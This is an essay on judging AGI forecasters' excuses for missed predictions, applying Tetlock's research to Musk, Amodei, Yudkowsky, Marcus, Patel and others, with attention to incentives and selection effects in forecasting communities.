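"Right, but at the wrong time" is the most tempting defence for AI forecasters because almost all of them expect AGI eventually and can repeat this defence after every miss.

The "right mistake" defense is more complicated. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a good reason to prepare for early dates even if their chance is only 10%, but that reason doesn't raise the chance to 60%. Collins reports that when Tetlock adjusted his scores to give the hedgehogs credit for cautious errors, they still did worse than the foxes.

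In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) said of the Iraq War that experts were again saying events had almost gone their way, or that they would be proved right later. He compared this to an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people draw the same lesson whatever happens.

### Four questions to ask about an excuse

Four questions help to separate a sound defence from a convenient one:

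- Did the forecaster mention this possibility before the date passed?
- Does the explanation change the probabilities that the forecaster gives next?
- Would the forecaster accept the same explanation from an opponent?
- Could anything still happen that would show the explanation to be wrong?

An explanation for a missed prediction is more credible if the forecaster mentioned the risk in advance, because anyone can find a cause for a delay afterwards. But an honest forecaster can be surprised by something nobody thought of, so an explanation given only afterwards can still be good. A forecaster who lists thirty possible causes has an excuse ready for any delay, and should have given a later date.

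Forecasters who sincerely believe their explanation for a missed prediction usually change their next forecast to match. If they blame a chip shortage for a one-year delay, they should say how long the shortage will last and move the next date accordingly. If they blame the unpredictability of AI, they should give a wider range next time, and they haven't taken their own explanation seriously if they name another exact year.

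Tetlock's experts often asked for credit for near misses, but Collins notes that almost none of them asked for leniency towards others whose predictions had failed. This double standard is easy to check for in a debate about AI. A forecaster who says that AGI is merely late should also be willing to consider a sceptic's claim that an AI breakthrough merely came early.

The question about future outcomes identifies explanations that could be given after any missed prediction, such as "The intelligence explosion has begun, but it isn't visible yet." "The delay came from a shortage of electricity, so progress will speed up within a year of the new power stations opening" is a much better explanation because it could turn out to be false.

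Judging an explanation for a missed prediction requires knowing what the forecaster originally said, and the forecaster's memory is a poor source. Collins reports that many of Tetlock's experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to the actual outcomes than they had.

### Musk's dates for AGI

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, has given many dates for AGI or something beyond it.

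| When he said it | What he predicted | By when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | Within five years |
| 2022 | AGI, most likely | 2029 |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human, "probably" | Around the end of 2025 |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than every human on earth | Within five years |
| May 2024 | AGI | "Next year" |
| Late 2025 | AGI from his own company | Within a couple of years, perhaps 2026 |
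| Early 2026 | The singularity | Already begun |

The 2020 statement comes from Boys Who Cried AI, a website that tracks such predictions, and the one about 2029 comes from Fortune (2022). Fortune (2024) reported the April 2024 interview. Tangermann quotes it in *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years, AI Will Be “Smarter* as "probably next year, within two years", which allows a few months longer. Gizmodo (2025) compared the May 2024 remark with the new date of 2026.

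Musk's 2029 date hasn't come yet, so Electrek (2026) goes too far in concluding that he has been wrong about AI every single time. His 2020 prediction and his two 2024 predictions for 2025 all failed because the AI he predicted didn't exist by the end of 2025, so a critic who counts three failures is largely counting the same one three times. His dates have also moved earlier as well as later. He implied 2025 in 2020, named 2029 in 2022, and went back to 2025 in 2024.

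Musk has named 2025, 2026 and 2029, which makes his record harder to defend. One of those dates will probably be close, so nobody should be impressed if he later points to it. Electrek describes his habit as missing a prediction and then quietly moving it. If a new date comes without an explanation of what went wrong with the old one, readers have nothing to test. He did blame a shortage for xAI's slow progress, but in the same April 2024 interview he predicted superhuman AI by the end of 2025. He already knew about the shortage when he chose that date, so it can't excuse the miss.

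His statement that "we have entered the Singularity" is worse because nobody can say what would have been different in early 2026 if the singularity had not begun. In 2024 he had defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human, which people could at least try to check. He has since replaced that with a claim nobody can disprove, as the religious groups did when they replaced a visible event with an invisible one.

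### Amodei's 90% of code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. When the six-month deadline passed in September, AI was writing far less than 90% of the world's code.

That October, Amodei defended the prediction by saying it was true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. He hadn't limited the original claim to those companies, and most listeners would have taken "the code" to mean code in general. He would surely not have accepted the same defence from a sceptic who had predicted that AI would be useless to programmers and then pointed to a few firms where it was useless.

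The claim about Anthropic is also hard to check, because "writing 90% of the code" can mean several things. If a programmer writes 100 lines of a finished product while an AI writes 900 lines of scripts that are used once and deleted, the AI has written 90% of the code, even though it may have written none of the product. A prediction about the share of lines in finished software would have been much harder to defend after a miss.

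Amodei could have made a better defence by saying that he was right about the direction but too early. Todd found that a listener who took company leaders' claims about the next six months to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. By that rule, Amodei's first deadline would have stretched to September 2026 at the latest. If he had admitted to a delay of up to a year, people would have known how to adjust his next prediction. By insisting that the original one came true, he implies that they needn't adjust his statements about 2027, which is bad advice.

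### Yudkowsky's disavowal

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. As a teenager in the 1990s, he wanted the singularity to happen as soon as possible and expected it early in the 21st century. Around 2001, his Singularity Institute hoped to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

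He later told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happened to share his name. He was giving the predictions up rather than protecting them, so this isn't a belief-system defence. He also fixed the cut-off, so he can't use it to disown anything he has written since. Most people would also allow a sceptic to disown what they wrote at 20.

Yudkowsky's disavowal is less helpful for understanding why his dates were wrong. He has written at length about his early mistakes, but mostly about his assumption that a very intelligent machine would automatically be good. Correcting that assumption explains why he stopped wanting AI to arrive quickly, but not why he had expected it so soon, and he could have corrected it while still making the same error about timing.

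In later years he has usually declined to give a date and has argued instead about what will happen if someone builds superintelligence. That is a sensible response to the failure of his early dates, but it means nobody can measure whether his judgement of timing has improved.

### Marcus and other sceptics

The same questions apply to people who predicted that AI would *not* do something. Gary Marcus called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy", and AI solved a Millennium Prize problem 14 months later. Marcus could defend himself in several ways.

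He could correctly say that solving a famous problem isn't AGI, so the solution doesn't disprove his claim that AGI won't arrive before 2029. But that doesn't justify what he said about Schmidt, whose forecast was about mathematics.

He could also say that the AI systems of 2026 work differently from the ones he was criticising. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that *pure* scaling, roughly making the same kind of model bigger with more data, had failed to produce AGI. In an interview, *‘Not on the Best Path’* (Hoffmann), he said that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". So he had limited his claim in advance. But calling a result a fantasy is a claim about the result, whatever method is used to achieve it. The defence would be much stronger if he had told Schmidt that AI could solve such problems only by some other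 method.

A defence based on checkable answers works against Marcus. In a draft from summer 2025, which he published later, he wrote that language models do well where companies can generate huge amounts of verifiable training data, and gave "apprentice-level coding" as an example. Mathematics is another such field, since a computer can check a proof, so his own theory gave him a reason to be careful about mathematics in particular. If he now says mathematics was always a special case, he should also say which other fields are special, before AI succeeds in them.

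In the same draft, he set a standard that he can't easily abandon. He wrote that the discussion of AGI risk becomes relevant only if AI can "outcompete human scientists and technologists", and that he saw no evidence of that outside menial work. By that standard, the discussion has become relevant, at least for mathematicians.

Marcus also made a prediction in the draft that is still open. He listed weaknesses of language models, including false statements, poor planning, weak causal reasoning and the lack of a stable model of the world, and wrote that expecting all of them to be solved in 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". The deadline, mid-2028 at the latest, makes this a better prediction than "pure fantasy". But it is very safe, because it fails only if every weakness is solved. If there were six independent weaknesses, each with an 80% chance of being solved by then, the chance of solving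 all six would be only 26%. Marcus could therefore be right even if he was far too pessimistic about each weakness.

Sceptics can also use the "off on timing" explanation. Someone who predicted in 2024 that AI progress would stall that year can say in 2026 that the stall is still coming, and can repeat this for as long as AI keeps improving.

### Patel's change of mind

People rarely announce that they were wrong before a deadline forces them to, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did so on November 13, 2026. In July 2025, he had suggested on the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Early in 2026, he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly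 arrive in 2027.

He gives reasons that other people can examine. One is METR's estimate, made after three months inside Anthropic, that the company's progress had doubled in speed. Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Over one summer, the OpenAI researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000.

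Mathematics affected him most. Two years earlier, he had asked Amodei why language models, which know so much about so many fields, couldn't connect ideas from different fields and make discoveries. By autumn 2026 they were doing this in mathematics. He had named the missing ability in public before AI acquired it, so he didn't choose his evidence after the fact.

The size of his revision is harder to judge. If he thought in July 2025 that AGI had the same chance of arriving each year until it arrived, his 60% by 2040 implied about a 22% chance, as of November 2026, that it would come by the end of 2030. If "I now expect" means 65%, he needed evidence six or seven times as probable if AGI is near as if it is far off. AI's results in mathematics might be that strong. However, "the best human experts in every field" is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI, so he probably needed evidence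 with a ratio above six or seven.

Patel's argument also depends on a disputable comparison between mathematics and AI research. Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but replies that AI companies don't need new theories. They need to try a huge number of well-defined ideas and keep the ones that make training more efficient, which is the kind of work AI already does well in mathematics. If progress in AI turns out to need deeper ideas, Patel will have been wrong to generalize from AI's success in mathematics.

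Patel has kept part of his old view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. He replies that he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn, and that people who think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work are totally wrong. Someone who had simply switched sides would be more likely to drop the old objection.

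Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that many of November's revisions came too late, and asks what people expected METR to report from inside Anthropic, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress. Suppose someone gives early AGI a 30% chance and is 80% sure that the report will confirm the companies' claims. If a contradiction would lower their forecast to 10%, confirmation should raise it only to 35%, because 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 10% = 30%. Anyone who jumped from 30% to 60% must have strongly doubted the companies or failed to think about the report beforehand.

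Doubting the companies was reasonable, since they profit when people believe them. An outside evaluator with access to the company provides evidence that a press release can't. Mowshowitz worries that some people now go too far and treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised "but not shocked" if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown.

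### Who gains from sounding urgent or sober

A company that needs investors has a reason to say that AGI is close. Such an incentive is a reason to check a forecast more carefully, though it doesn't show that the date is wrong. Fortune observed in 2024 that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially for products he is trying to sell. Electrek connected the claims he made about AGI in early 2026 with Tesla's falling sales and profits.

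Campaigners and commentators also gain from urgency. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that more prominent forecasters tended to be more overconfident, and that journalists preferred decisive forecasters to those who kept qualifying their answers. People who can't check a forecaster's record rely on fame, institutional affiliation and the amount of detail in a scenario, none of which is a good guide to accuracy.

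Sounding cautious also has rewards. A researcher who says AGI is decades away won't look foolish next year or be accused of selling anything. When Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, many readers accused him of believing company hype. His forecasts then proved too slow. Anyone who moved their dates later to avoid such accusations made their forecasts less accurate.

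People can easily explain any forecast by an incentive, so these explanations need checking too. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs said they had been trying to attract attention, not to be accurate, but he found no apparent relation between this motive and people's accuracy.

Detailed scenarios can mislead even people who have no incentive to believe them. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then had them divide the possibilities into many smaller stories about elections, referendums and the economy. The probabilities should still have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158%, and 209% among the foxes, the more open-minded experts. Each story seemed more likely once someone had imagined it. A group whose job is to imagine how AI might take over could make the same mistake, even if its members are open-minded and sincere.

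### Whether people changed their minds or the membership changed

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, attend its conferences and write about it. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether an intelligence explosion is near. People who think one is a century away have little reason to join these discussions.

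Changes in membership can move a community's forecast without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a community has 100 members, 40 of whom expect AGI within ten years. It becomes fashionable and attracts 100 more, 80 of whom expect AGI within ten years. The share who expect it rises from 40% to 60%. If 30 of the original 40 had instead left in embarrassment after a missed date, the share would have fallen to 10 out of 70, or 14%, and the community would have appeared to learn from its mistake.

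Selection also weakens the usual case for trusting a group's average. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors cancelled out. But Tetlock's hedgehogs held many ideologies. If people join a community because they share one big idea, they will tend to err in the same direction, and averaging won't cancel their errors.

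The critics think this has happened. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls the predictions of people worried about AI doom "nearly without exception, wrong". Mock's main complaint is that these people assume politicians and executives will respond sensibly to arguments, and so fail to foresee spite, impulsiveness and petty rivalry. One reader of Marcus's post summarized the charge as a three-line computer program that announces the sky will fall soon, waits until "soon" arrives, and then repeats the announcement.

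Forecasters can answer much of this criticism from their track record. Todd found that most groups underestimated recent progress in AI. Forecasters were also ahead of outsiders on many questions that had definite answers, which would not have happened if their community only repeated itself. Mock's criticism is stronger on politics, where even *AI 2027*, which did well on technology, misjudged the Chinese government and the public. But misjudging how governments will react to AI is a different error from misjudging when it will arrive.

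The reply doesn't rule out selection bias, because a biased group can still be right for a while. To measure the effect of selection, someone has to survey the same people every year and report separately on those who stayed in the group and those who joined or left. Without such a study, the best evidence comes from individuals whose earlier views are on record.

Several of them did change their forecasts in 2026, including Patel and the mathematician Olle Häggström, though Häggström's case is less independent. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), Häggström writes that he was already shortening his forecasts because of recent events when he heard the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tell Patel that an AI takeover might plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months. He gave this considerable weight because it came from Christiano.

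Ege Erdil is more useful, because he has long been sceptical of early dates. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 Metacast interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu, he expected AI that could fully replace a remote worker in around 2045, sooner than the title suggests. When he debated Kokotajlo in late November 2026, he gave 2040 as his median for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He seems to have moved only about five years earlier, though the milestones may not be identical. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would produce AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

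Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that year's AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo's prediction is bolder, but Erdil's may be easier to settle, because one game that AI still can't beat at the end of the year would show that he was wrong.
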